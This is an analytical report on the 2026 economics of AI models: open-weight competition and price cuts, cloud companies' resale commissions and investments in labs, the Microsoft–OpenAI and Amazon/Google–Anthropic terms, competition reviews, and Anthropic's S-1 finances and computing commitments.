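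Finally, customers may be overpaying. Nagle and Yue looked on OpenRouter for closed models that customers used even though an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. They estimated that moving this work to the open models would cut average prices by more than 70 per cent and would have saved customers across the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025.

That total is probably much too high. A saving of $24.8 billion from a 70 per cent price cut implies about $35 billion of spending on model access. Menlo's higher estimate of companies' total generative AI spending that year, including applications, was $37 billion, and its mid-year estimate of API spending was $8.4 billion a year. Nagle and Yue had to scale up from a gateway with just under 1 per cent of the market, so a small error in that percentage would change the result a lot. The calculation also assumes that benchmark scores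 fully measure quality. If they miss qualities that customers pay for, some of the spending counted as waste was worthwhile. Still, how quickly Vercel's customers moved in 2026 suggests that some of the earlier premium did not reflect a deliberate choice.

### The price cuts of 2026

In July Anthropic had no very cheap model. Its least expensive, Claude Haiku 4.5, cost just over two thirds of the average price on Vercel's gateway, while OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano cost a sixth of the average and DeepSeek V4 Flash a sixteenth. Anthropic customers who wanted to save that much had to switch providers, but OpenAI customers could move to Nano, as many did. Nano accounted for 85 per cent of the volume that OpenAI added that month.

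OpenAI cut prices first. On 30 July it lowered the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, excluding OpenRouter's own promotion from the discounts recorded there. Rike and Buchanan report that Anthropic cut Haiku's price by 90 per cent to match Luna when it released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October. That puts Haiku's price at about a fifteenth of July's gateway average, almost exactly level with DeepSeek V4 Flash. By mid-November 15.4 per cent of Vercel's teams had used the new Haiku.

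The labs cut prices much less for their best models, by only a fifth. Anthropic's most expensive model used to cost 10 times as much as its cheapest and now costs 80 times as much. This is roughly what one would expect if open-weight models compete strongly for cheap work and weakly for difficult work, but it doesn't prove that they caused the cuts. Anthropic was matching a closed rival, and running costs may also have fallen.

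Small price cuts on their best models may cost labs more than large cuts on their cheapest ones. A lab might earn 5 per cent of its revenue from its cheapest model and 40 per cent from its best. If customers don't change their use, a 90 per cent price cut on the cheapest model loses 4.5 per cent of revenue, while a 20 per cent cut on the best loses 8 per cent. Use of the cheapest model would have to rise tenfold to restore its revenue. Use of Luna on OpenRouter rose nearly 14-fold when its price fell by 90 per cent.

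Ramp's payment data shows that spending flattened during these months but did not fall. Median spending among the top 1 per cent of businesses rose by only about 3 per cent between July and October, and token spending with OpenAI and Anthropic hardly grew in October. Anthropic's revenue had been growing by about 25 per cent a month in the year to mid-2026, so this is a sharp slowdown, at least among American businesses of the kind that use Ramp. Lower prices are one explanation, though most of the period came before the October cut. Customers may also have moved to cheaper models, or the heaviest users may have run out of work to automate for the time being. Ramp records dollars, not tokens, so its figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

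### Are models becoming a commodity?

A commodity is a product, such as wheat or copper, that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that models are becoming commodities because followers catch up cheaply and customers can switch easily. On this view, a lab can't charge much above its running cost for long.

Events in the summer of 2026 support both premises. Followers caught up within months, and customers switched models. On Vercel's gateway, 81 per cent of July's tokens went to models that had not been there six months earlier. For simple work, prices at the three cheapest sellers have converged, and it is hard to see what protects sellers' margins on that work.

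The rest of the market doesn't support the conclusion that models are becoming interchangeable. If they were, customers who can switch with one line of code should stop paying a large premium, and the most expensive lab should lose revenue first. Instead, Anthropic had more than 60 per cent of gateway spending in every month up to July, and its average price rose relative to everyone else's. Vercel's reading is that customers first decide how good a model the task needs, then choose by price among the models that are good enough. Models behave much like a commodity only within such a group.

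The groups change over time, however, which makes the commodity argument stronger than a single month's data suggests. Work that needs the best closed model today will need only a good open one in about four months. A lab therefore keeps losing its premium on old abilities and has to earn it on new ones, which it can do as long as customers find uses for each improvement. If the models of 2026 turned out to be good enough for most work, spending would shift towards cheaper models even while the best ones kept improving. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 deserve attention for this reason, since customers pay substantial sums for them in the kind of work that brings Anthropic most of its revenue.

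### When a lab gains by giving its model away

All of this pressure depends on somebody continuing to publish strong models. A lab that does so lets rivals host them and gives up most of its profit on access. It may gain from extra sales of something else, such as computing power, advertising or consulting. Let m be its profit on each unit of model use while the model is closed, k the profit on the other things that go with each unit, and q the quantity it sells. If it opens the model, use grows to Q, but the lab supplies the other things for only a fraction s of it. Opening the model pays if

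s × k × Q > (m + k) × q

A lab with the leading model might sell 100 units at a profit of $5 each and earn another $1 per unit from side business, for $600 in total. If opening the model tripled use and the lab kept half of the side business, it would earn only $150. A follower with a slightly worse model might sell only 5 units, at a profit of $1 each plus $1 from side business, for $10 in total. If opening its model raised use to 100 units and it kept half of the side business, it would earn $50. Leaders therefore earn more by keeping their models closed and followers by opening theirs, which is close to what has happened. On 1 September, the top four models on Mozilla's chart were closed and the next four were open.

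The formula omits the cost of training because the lab has already spent that money when it decides whether to publish, but the cost matters for the next model. The follower in the example will not train another unless it can pay for it with that $50 or investors' money, and a follower that catches up has less reason to publish. A company with a large business elsewhere, such as a cloud or chip company, has a high k and can afford to keep training and publishing models for longer.

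The formula also sets the lab's revenue from access to zero once the weights are public, which is too pessimistic. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 itself. In July its share of spending on Vercel's gateway quadrupled to 2.3 per cent, at prices far above DeepSeek's. Such a large model is hard to host, so its developer may have some time before rivals can run it as cheaply.

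## What cloud companies earn from other firms' models

Amazon, Microsoft and Google host open-weight models, and they also make money from closed models that other companies built. They rent computing power to the labs that train and run those models. They resell access through their own platforms, such as Amazon's Bedrock, and keep part of the price. They also own shares in the labs. Amazon does all three with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon held a stake worth about $74 billion on paper and sold Claude through Bedrock, and that Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade.

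### Commission and rent

The best public figures on resale come from Anthropic's stock-market filing. In 2025 customers bought $2.16 billion of Anthropic's services through Amazon's and Google's clouds, or 47 per cent of the company's revenue, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic paid the two clouds about $351 million, roughly 16 per cent of those sales, according to a Reuters calculation relayed by 龙 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. In the first half of 2026, sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48 per cent of revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

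This commission is small for a cloud company. Anthropic's revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion. If the clouds still kept 16 per cent of what they sold, they earned about $1.25 billion between them, or $630 million a quarter. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had operating income of $16.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Even if Amazon had received all of the commission and had no costs, the commission would have been less than 4 per cent of that.

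Renting computing capacity to model developers brings in more money than selling their models. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year, which is about 6 per cent of AWS's current annual sales. But Amazon has to buy chips, buildings and electricity to provide that capacity, while selling another firm's model through its existing platform costs it little.

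### Gross and net revenue

When a cloud company sells a lab's model, the lab may report the full price as revenue (the gross method) or only what it receives (the net method). The choice depends on which company counts as the principal, the one that controls the product and is responsible to the customer for it.

Take the earlier example of a $100 sale on which the cloud keeps $20, and suppose that the lab also pays $50 to run the model:

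| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
| Gross profit | $50 (50% of revenue) | $30 (37.5%) |
| Cloud's cut, as a selling cost | $20 | none |
| Left for research, salaries and profit | $30 (30%) | $30 (37.5%) |

Under the gross method, the lab reports a quarter more revenue and a higher gross margin, but a smaller percentage of its revenue is left after expenses. If the lab rents its computing power from the cloud company that made the sale, that company receives $70 of the customer's $100.

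Anthropic uses the gross method, counting the full sale as revenue and recording the cloud companies' share as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic replies that it is the principal in these sales and is following the accounting rules. An accounting professor told Axios that two companies with the same business model can legitimately report revenue differently, depending on their contracts.

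Anthropic would still have had more revenue than OpenAI under the net method. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that this method would reduce its revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. With 48 per cent of sales going through clouds, that implies cloud companies keep 12.5 to 21 per cent of those sales, which fits the 16 per cent for 2025. At the time, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was above $40 billion, so Anthropic's lead would have been about $19 billion to $21 billion.

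The same choice affects the clouds' own figures. A cloud should record only its $20 if the lab is the principal, but $100 if the cloud is. Some of the difference in growth between two cloud companies could therefore come from their contracts with labs.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI terms

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its only cloud supplier. It has put in $13 billion and owns about 27 per cent of the company, according to Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*. For years each company paid the other a share of revenue, as PPC Land explains.

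OpenAI then loosened the arrangement in steps. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply computing power and kept only the right to match rivals' offers. In October it gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy more from Microsoft's Azure cloud, a commitment that Particle News puts at $250 billion. OpenAI then planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

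Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud, although new ones normally still come to Azure first. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a revenue share, while OpenAI keeps paying one to Microsoft at the same percentage through 2030, up to a fixed total. These payments no longer depend on OpenAI's progress towards artificial general intelligence, a system that matches or exceeds human ability.

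The announcement gave neither the percentage nor the cap. A source told CNBC that the rate stays at 20 per cent, as Quartz (2026) relays, and The Information reported a cap of $38 billion. At 20 per cent, OpenAI reaches the cap after

$38 billion ÷ 0.20 = $190 billion of revenue

assuming that the rate applies to all its revenue and that payments before April don't count towards the cap. If revenue stayed at $40 billion a year, OpenAI would pay $8 billion a year, or about $37 billion by the end of 2030. The cap would then make no difference. But OpenAI expects to grow quickly. Business Chief reports an estimated saving of $97 billion, which means payments of $135 billion without the cap, and therefore about $675 billion of revenue. On that forecast Microsoft would receive less than 6 per cent of OpenAI's revenue over the period. Its income from the revenue share would stop growing with OpenAI's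 sales once the cap was reached, though its shares would still gain.

The change also benefited Microsoft, which under the published terms can sell OpenAI's models on Azure and keep everything customers pay beyond the cost of running them. If the revenue share covers OpenAI's sales through Amazon, Microsoft earns money from those too, until OpenAI reaches the cap. OpenAI might then pay both a commission to Amazon and a revenue share to Microsoft on the same sale, which would give it a good reason to sell directly.

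### Amazon's and Google's terms with Anthropic

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026. It put in $8 billion between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, and bought $10 billion of preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026. It has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity under their commercial agreements.

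*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $6.2 billion of Amazon's older loans to Anthropic have not become shares, because converting them would have taken Amazon over the 12 per cent stake its agreement allows. When the loans fall due, Amazon has the unusual option of recovering the money by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements. Amazon may owe Anthropic a lot at any time, because it collects money from Claude's customers. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60 per cent of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic.

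Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. The agreement offers up to $20 billion more through December 2030, on conditions that include revenue targets. Google may also buy up to $10 billion of shares at the offering price when Anthropic goes public, which would reduce the remaining financing by the same amount. Google's ownership limit is 14.99 per cent, but it can waive that limit, and Amazon can waive its own.

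The investments come with little formal control. The class of shares that Anthropic's business partners mainly hold carries no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Any influence Amazon and Google have over Anthropic probably comes more from supplying its computing power and selling its models.

### Gains on shares

Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. When Anthropic sells new shares at a higher price, Amazon revalues the similar shares it already owns and records the increase as income.

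A rough calculation reproduces the figure. Amazon held about $32 billion of preferred stock at the price of Anthropic's February funding round and bought $5 billion more under its April agreement. The May round valued each share at roughly 2.35 times the February price:

$37 billion × 1.35 = $50 billion

Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other pre-tax income for the quarter, mostly from Anthropic, compared with $27.5 billion of operating income from all its businesses. Its net income more than tripled to $62.6 billion. In the third quarter, net income fell to $20.7 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, when Anthropic had contributed a gain of $9.5 billion.

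Such gains can also reverse. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter after gaining $10.73 billion a year earlier (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). An analyst quoted in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributed the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX, so it is not evidence that Anthropic lost value.

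Microsoft's accounts look quite different because it has recorded its share of OpenAI's losses instead of revaluing its stake at each new price. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show that its OpenAI investment added $207 million to net income in the third calendar quarter of 2026, after subtracting $3.1 billion a year earlier. Net income rose by 32 per cent including the effect of OpenAI and by 18 per cent without it. Comparing these figures with Amazon's is a poor way to judge which company made the better investment.

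Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* argues that an investor's gain appears as a charge in the lab's accounts. This is true of convertible notes, because the lab owes more as its shares rise in value. Revaluing ordinary or preferred shares usually creates no charge for the lab. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, and it attributed $72.4 billion of that to changes in the value of notes and similar obligations. That $72.4 billion was not spent on running models, just as Amazon's $50.5 billion did not come from customers.

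### Rising profits and negative cash flow

The clouds' operating results exclude gains on lab shares, which makes them a better guide to what the companies earn from their customers. For the third quarter of 2026 they were:

| | Sales | Growth in a year | Operating income | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | $17.8 billion | 38.6% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $11.1 billion | 36.2% |
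| Azure | – | 48% | – | – |

The AWS figures come from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). In these results, Microsoft reports Azure's growth but does not report its sales or profit separately.

Margins have risen along with sales. A year earlier they were about 35 per cent at AWS and 24 per cent at Google Cloud. Both businesses kept just under half of each additional dollar of sales as operating income. Some of that income comes from ordinary storage, databases and office software, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies earn from AI models. But demand for AI hasn't ruined their margins, despite their heavy spending on chips.

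Their cash flow is much worse. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left from its operations after buying property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion in the twelve months to September, down from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier (Newsroom America, *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%*, 2026). Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. This exceeds AWS's annual sales, although it also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Gerut reports that Alphabet expects to invest $200 billion this year and $300 billion next year, and that it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June.

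A company's profit can rise while its cash falls because it spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it. For example, a cloud company that buys $60 billion of servers and expects them to last six years subtracts $10 billion a year from its profit. If the servers bring in $20 billion a year after electricity and staff, the company reports a $10 billion profit in the first year, although its cash has fallen by $40 billion. Its profit over the six years totals $60 billion.

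If rents halve after the second year because newer chips are better or demand has weakened, the servers bring in $80 billion over their life instead of $120 billion. Total profit drops from $60 billion to $20 billion, but the results for the first two years are the same in both cases. The 2026 margins are therefore good evidence that customers want the capacity now, but much weaker evidence that the investment will pay off.

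Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects AWS to grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 and to reach a trillion dollars in annual sales within five to ten years. But Amazon's shares fell by 7 per cent after its results. Alphabet's fell by more than 11 per cent, partly because growth in its search business slowed.

### Bargaining between clouds and labs

A cloud company can charge a lab a high price for computing power when the lab can't get it elsewhere. Suppose some capacity costs the cloud company $60 to provide and is worth $100 to the lab. The company can charge almost $100 if every other data centre is full, but no more than $70 if another cloud company offers the same capacity at that price.

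Data centres are currently close to full. Jassy told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity almost as fast. The contracts also strengthen the clouds' position. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total. Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. According to Zinner, it can leave these agreements early only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. It may also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if Microsoft never delivers the capacity.

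The labs have spread their purchases to limit this power. Anthropic rents from all three big clouds and from SpaceXAI, and leases equipment from Broadcom, a chip company. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can cancel their agreements with 90 days' notice. Both Anthropic and OpenAI can sell their models through several clouds, so a cloud that demanded too large a commission might lose the business to a competitor. The April amendment suggests that a strong lab can improve its terms even when its supplier owns more than a quarter of it.

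Buying chips from more suppliers gives a lab less independence than it may seem to. Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity on TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and some of it will come from outside Google's own data centres. Google designs the chips and can profit from them wherever they run. Amazon plans to offer its Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. A lab could then leave Amazon's cloud and still buy Amazon's chips.

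The cloud companies also depend on the labs. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion in sales that are contracted but not yet delivered, and Anthropic's commitment could account for up to 19 per cent of it. Microsoft reports a similar backlog of $677 billion, and OpenAI's $250 billion commitment could account for up to 37 per cent of that. These percentages are upper limits, because the cloud companies have already delivered part of the capacity and may not count every commitment in full. If a large lab failed and couldn't pay for what it had contracted, its suppliers would have to find other customers for the data centres, quite possibly when demand was weak everywhere.

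Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two to three years, and expects most companies to use several. That would be very good for Amazon, because closely competing labs would depend on Bedrock more than Amazon would depend on any one lab. But in Menlo's survey, two labs received 86 per cent of companies' API spending in 2026. If that continues, a cloud that can't offer both Claude and GPT will lose customers, and the two labs can bargain harder over commission.

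### Investments that return as sales

Critics of these arrangements worry that cloud companies are paying for their own growth. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on that company's computing power, the company reports $10 billion of sales. At a margin of 38 per cent, it also reports $3.8 billion of operating income, even if the lab has no customers. In cash terms, it has spent $6.2 billion to provide the computing power and received shares in the lab in return.

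That can be a sensible trade if the shares turn out to be worth more than $6.2 billion, but the $10 billion is misleading as evidence that customers want AI. The same deals can also raise the price of the shares. Peterson notes that investors who supply computing power may gain from selling it to the lab as well as from their stakes, so they could rationally pay more for a share than an investor who sells the lab nothing.

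Some contracts link the two payments directly. Amazon's remaining financing depends on Anthropic's capacity targets, and Broadcom gives Anthropic credit specifically for the rent on its equipment.

Amazon's and Google's investments, though, cover only part of Anthropic's cloud bill. If Amazon provides the remaining $15 billion, its investment will total $33 billion, or 30 per cent of what Anthropic has to spend on AWS. Google's $10 billion purchase and the $20 billion it may still provide equal 26 per cent of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, so customers are already paying for a lot of it. Circular financing explains how Anthropic could afford its computing power in its early years better than it explains AWS's growth in 2026.

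The danger is greater if the labs' customers stop increasing their spending. Labs would then need new investment to pay bills they can't cancel, and a cloud company might invest again rather than let its largest customer default. The cloud company's sales would look healthy to outsiders for some time.

### What competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission began examining these partnerships in January 2024. A year later, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covers Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff found that the agreements gave the cloud companies rights to a share of revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted or to restrict what the labs did. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services, which is the circular payment that critics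 describe.

The staff warned that the partnerships could leave other developers short of computing power and skilled engineers, make it expensive for a lab to change clouds, and give the cloud companies technical and business information that their rivals lacked. The report did not accuse any company of breaking the law. Bloomberg had reported in November 2024 that the FTC was opening a broader investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

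The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked a narrower question, whether each partnership amounted to a merger that it had the power to investigate. It decided that none of the three did, for different reasons:

- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024):** Anthropic's UK sales were too small, and so was the two companies' combined share of any relevant market.
- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024):** Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that UK merger law covers.
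- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025):** Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not moved from there to actual control.

The CMA therefore never decided whether the partnerships harmed competition. Its reasoning on Amazon is already dated, because Anthropic's revenue has since multiplied and a new deal would probably not escape review on size alone. The European Commission had likewise concluded in June 2024 that Microsoft did not have lasting control of OpenAI.

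The CMA also separately investigated the whole cloud market. In July 2025 its inquiry group concluded that competition was not working well, and recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft a special status that would let it impose rules on them. The main problems it identified were the cost and technical difficulty of changing clouds and Microsoft's terms for running its software on rival clouds.

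Contract changes have since reduced some of the worries about exclusive deals. OpenAI can sell through any cloud, and all three large clouds sell Claude. However, the cost of leaving a cloud has probably risen now that Anthropic has minimum payments running into the 2030s. The worry about information also remains. 龙 reports that Anthropic warned investors in a draft of its filing that cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate computing power and how hard they promote its models.

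## What model labs keep of their revenue

Amazon, Microsoft and Google publish accounts every quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't have to while they were private, so outsiders relied on leaks and run rates. Anthropic's finances became public on 26 October 2026, when it filed its S-1, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to American investors. The filing included accounts through June, and an amendment on 2 November added the third quarter.

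### From heavy losses to roughly breaking even

In 2025 Anthropic had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and an operating loss of over $8 billion. An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business, including research and salaries, exceed revenue. It excludes changes in the value of a company's debts and investments. Anthropic had more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter.

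| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 4.6 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing costs ($ billion) | about 7.4 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating result ($ billion) | below −8 | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Computing costs per $100 of revenue | about $160 | $72 | $48 | $58 |

Most of these figures come from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. The first-quarter costs and the 2025 computing total are calculated from the other figures. The second quarter of 2026 was the only profitable quarter of the last seven, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

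Anthropic also reports adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, or 10 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue. Without the adjustments, it lost $693 million. The adjustments exclude $2.3 billion of non-cash costs, such as employee pay in shares and certain charitable gifts. Giving shares to employees leaves the other shareholders owning less of the company, so the adjusted figure is a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay its bills than to what its owners keep.

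It can pay them at the moment. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025.

### Why the net loss was $80 billion

The rising value of convertible notes and similar obligations accounts for most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026.

Suppose a lab borrows $100 million and lets the lender take 10 million shares instead of repayment. At $10 a share, those shares are worth the amount of the loan. If new investors later pay $30 a share, the lender's claim is worth $300 million. The lab has to record the extra $200 million as a loss, even though it has paid nothing more.

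Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, so its notes became much more valuable and its recorded loss grew. The notes rose in value again in the third quarter, which accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss. Over the nine months, the operating loss was $1.26 billion, about 1 per cent of the $104 billion net loss.

A lab whose business was doing worse could have reported a much smaller net loss because its shares had gained less value. The charge still matters to shareholders, because the lenders can exchange their notes for shares worth far more than they lent, which reduces everyone else's stake. This has given Amazon and the other noteholders part of what investors expect Anthropic to earn in future.

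### Where $100 of second-quarter revenue went

*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, Fortune, 2026) reports second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and computing costs of $5.6 billion. Computing costs were therefore about 48% of revenue.

That $48 includes training. Sacra notes that the computing figure covers more than answering customers' requests, so subtracting it from revenue doesn't give a gross margin, which counts only the cost of serving customers. An estimate from before the filing also suggests that the figure includes training. Epoch AI, a research group, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. The total of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.4 billion implied by the accounts, while a figure covering only customers' requests should be nearer $2.7 billion.

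The split of the $48 between training and serving is less certain. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. Those can't both be parts of the computing line, which came to only $8.9 billion for the period. The $9.7 billion may include researchers' pay. If the $2.4 billion is right, serving customers took only about $15 of each $100. But this cost would then have risen by 135 per cent while revenue grew 14-fold. That would be a surprisingly large gain in efficiency, even with falling running costs.

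The division matters less than it might seem, since Anthropic reportedly earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old. If the company stopped training for a quarter, it could look extremely profitable, but it might soon lose much of its revenue.

The rest of the $100 can only be divided roughly:

| | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, including training | $48 | $58 |
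| Commission to cloud companies (estimate) | $8 | $8 |
| Pay in shares and non-cash donations | $11 | $18 |
| Everything else, including salaries paid in cash | $25 | $19 |
| Operating result | +$8 | −$3 |

The commission estimate assumes that 48 per cent of sales went through cloud marketplaces and that the cloud companies kept 16 per cent of those sales, as they did in 2025. The third row is the difference between the adjusted and the ordinary operating result. Staff costs are spread over two rows, and Epoch AI could not separate them either. Employees probably received more of each $100 of second-quarter revenue than Anthropic kept, since pay in shares alone could account for up to $11.

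Cloud companies probably earned more from that revenue than Anthropic did. If they made the same margin on the $48 as Amazon's and Google's cloud divisions make on all their sales, they kept about $18 of it as profit, not counting their commission. That is more than twice Anthropic's $8. The comparison is rough because a customer as large as Anthropic may pay less than others, and some of its capacity comes from SpaceXAI and smaller suppliers.

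### What changed in the third quarter

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after growing by 144 per cent the quarter before. Growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion of added revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. The adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

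Lower prices explain a small part of the slowdown. Anthropic estimates that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If customers had used just as much at the old prices, growth would have been 52 per cent, still far below 144 per cent.

Mowshowitz blames the models. Users disliked several versions of Opus but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's data retention rules also made Fable less attractive, and demand may be weaker in summer. These are one observer's impressions, but they fit spending data from OpenRouter, where OpenAI overtook Anthropic in September.

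Anthropic ran short of the computing power it had booked in advance and paid $5.0 billion for capacity under short-term commitments. This capacity cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts, according to the amendment quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The size of the premium isn't public, but it can be roughly estimated by comparison with the second quarter. If computing had taken the same share of revenue as it did then, it would have cost $1.7 billion less. If the short-term premium explains that whole difference, the $5.0 billion of capacity would have cost $3.3 billion at long-term prices, a premium of about 50 per cent.

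Anthropic's profit was erased by both its computing costs, which MarketWatch blamed, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of $1.4 billion for the quarter, or 8.5 per cent of revenue, almost the same margin as in the second quarter. Computing costs did reduce the margin, but slower growth in other costs offset much of the effect.

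### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic buys computing power years ahead and sells it mostly by the token. In the first nine months of 2026, 79 per cent of its revenue came from usage charges and 21 per cent from subscriptions. Kahn sees a mismatch because many customers can cut their use at short notice while Anthropic still owes its suppliers.

By the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than two and a half months of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic had committed to pay $69.8 billion for computing and infrastructure over the following twelve months, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue. If sales stopped growing, these payments, which don't include salaries, would exceed its revenue for that period.

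Anthropic would need about $120 billion of revenue in those twelve months to keep computing costs at $58 of every $100 it earns, and about $145 billion to bring them back to $48. Both figures are somewhat too high if part of the $69.8 billion pays for equipment, because the accounts would spread that cost over several years. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, so reaching either figure would require a lot of growth, though much less than Anthropic achieved over the past year.

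Much of that growth has come from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that the customers it had a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. This shows strong growth in demand but doesn't secure future revenue, because customers who can raise their spending ninefold in a year without signing a long contract can also cut it quickly.

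Booking too little capacity is also expensive, as the third quarter showed, because a lab that underestimates demand has to rent at short notice or turn customers away. Booking too much means paying for idle chips, but Anthropic has decided that running short is the greater danger. It has started to equip some dedicated data centres itself, which should replace expensive short-term capacity but ties up far more of its own money. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million.

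### How much Anthropic has promised to spend

The first version of the S-1 left the total of Anthropic's commitments blank, so reporters and analysts added up the contracts for themselves. Their totals differ mainly because they counted different things:

| Published in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October, Kahn | at least $475 billion | Cloud computing from Anthropic's main partners |
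| 26 October, Kahn | up to $750 billion | The same, plus leases of chips |
| 27 October, Tully | $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment leases |
| 28 October, Mowshowitz | about $800 billion | Computing commitments as a whole |
| 3 November, Rijo | $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, including short-term ones, leases that have not begun and deals signed after September |

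The last total comes from Anthropic itself and is the most complete. Most of the increase from October is probably due to this wider scope, but some reflects new spending, since the commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion, or 70 per cent, of the $630 billion. If the November total includes all of those contracts, at least 49 per cent of the $895.4 billion is fixed. The rest may be easier to cancel. The SpaceXAI agreement, which has a 90-day notice period, appears to be worth about $120 billion, judging by the difference between published totals with and without it.

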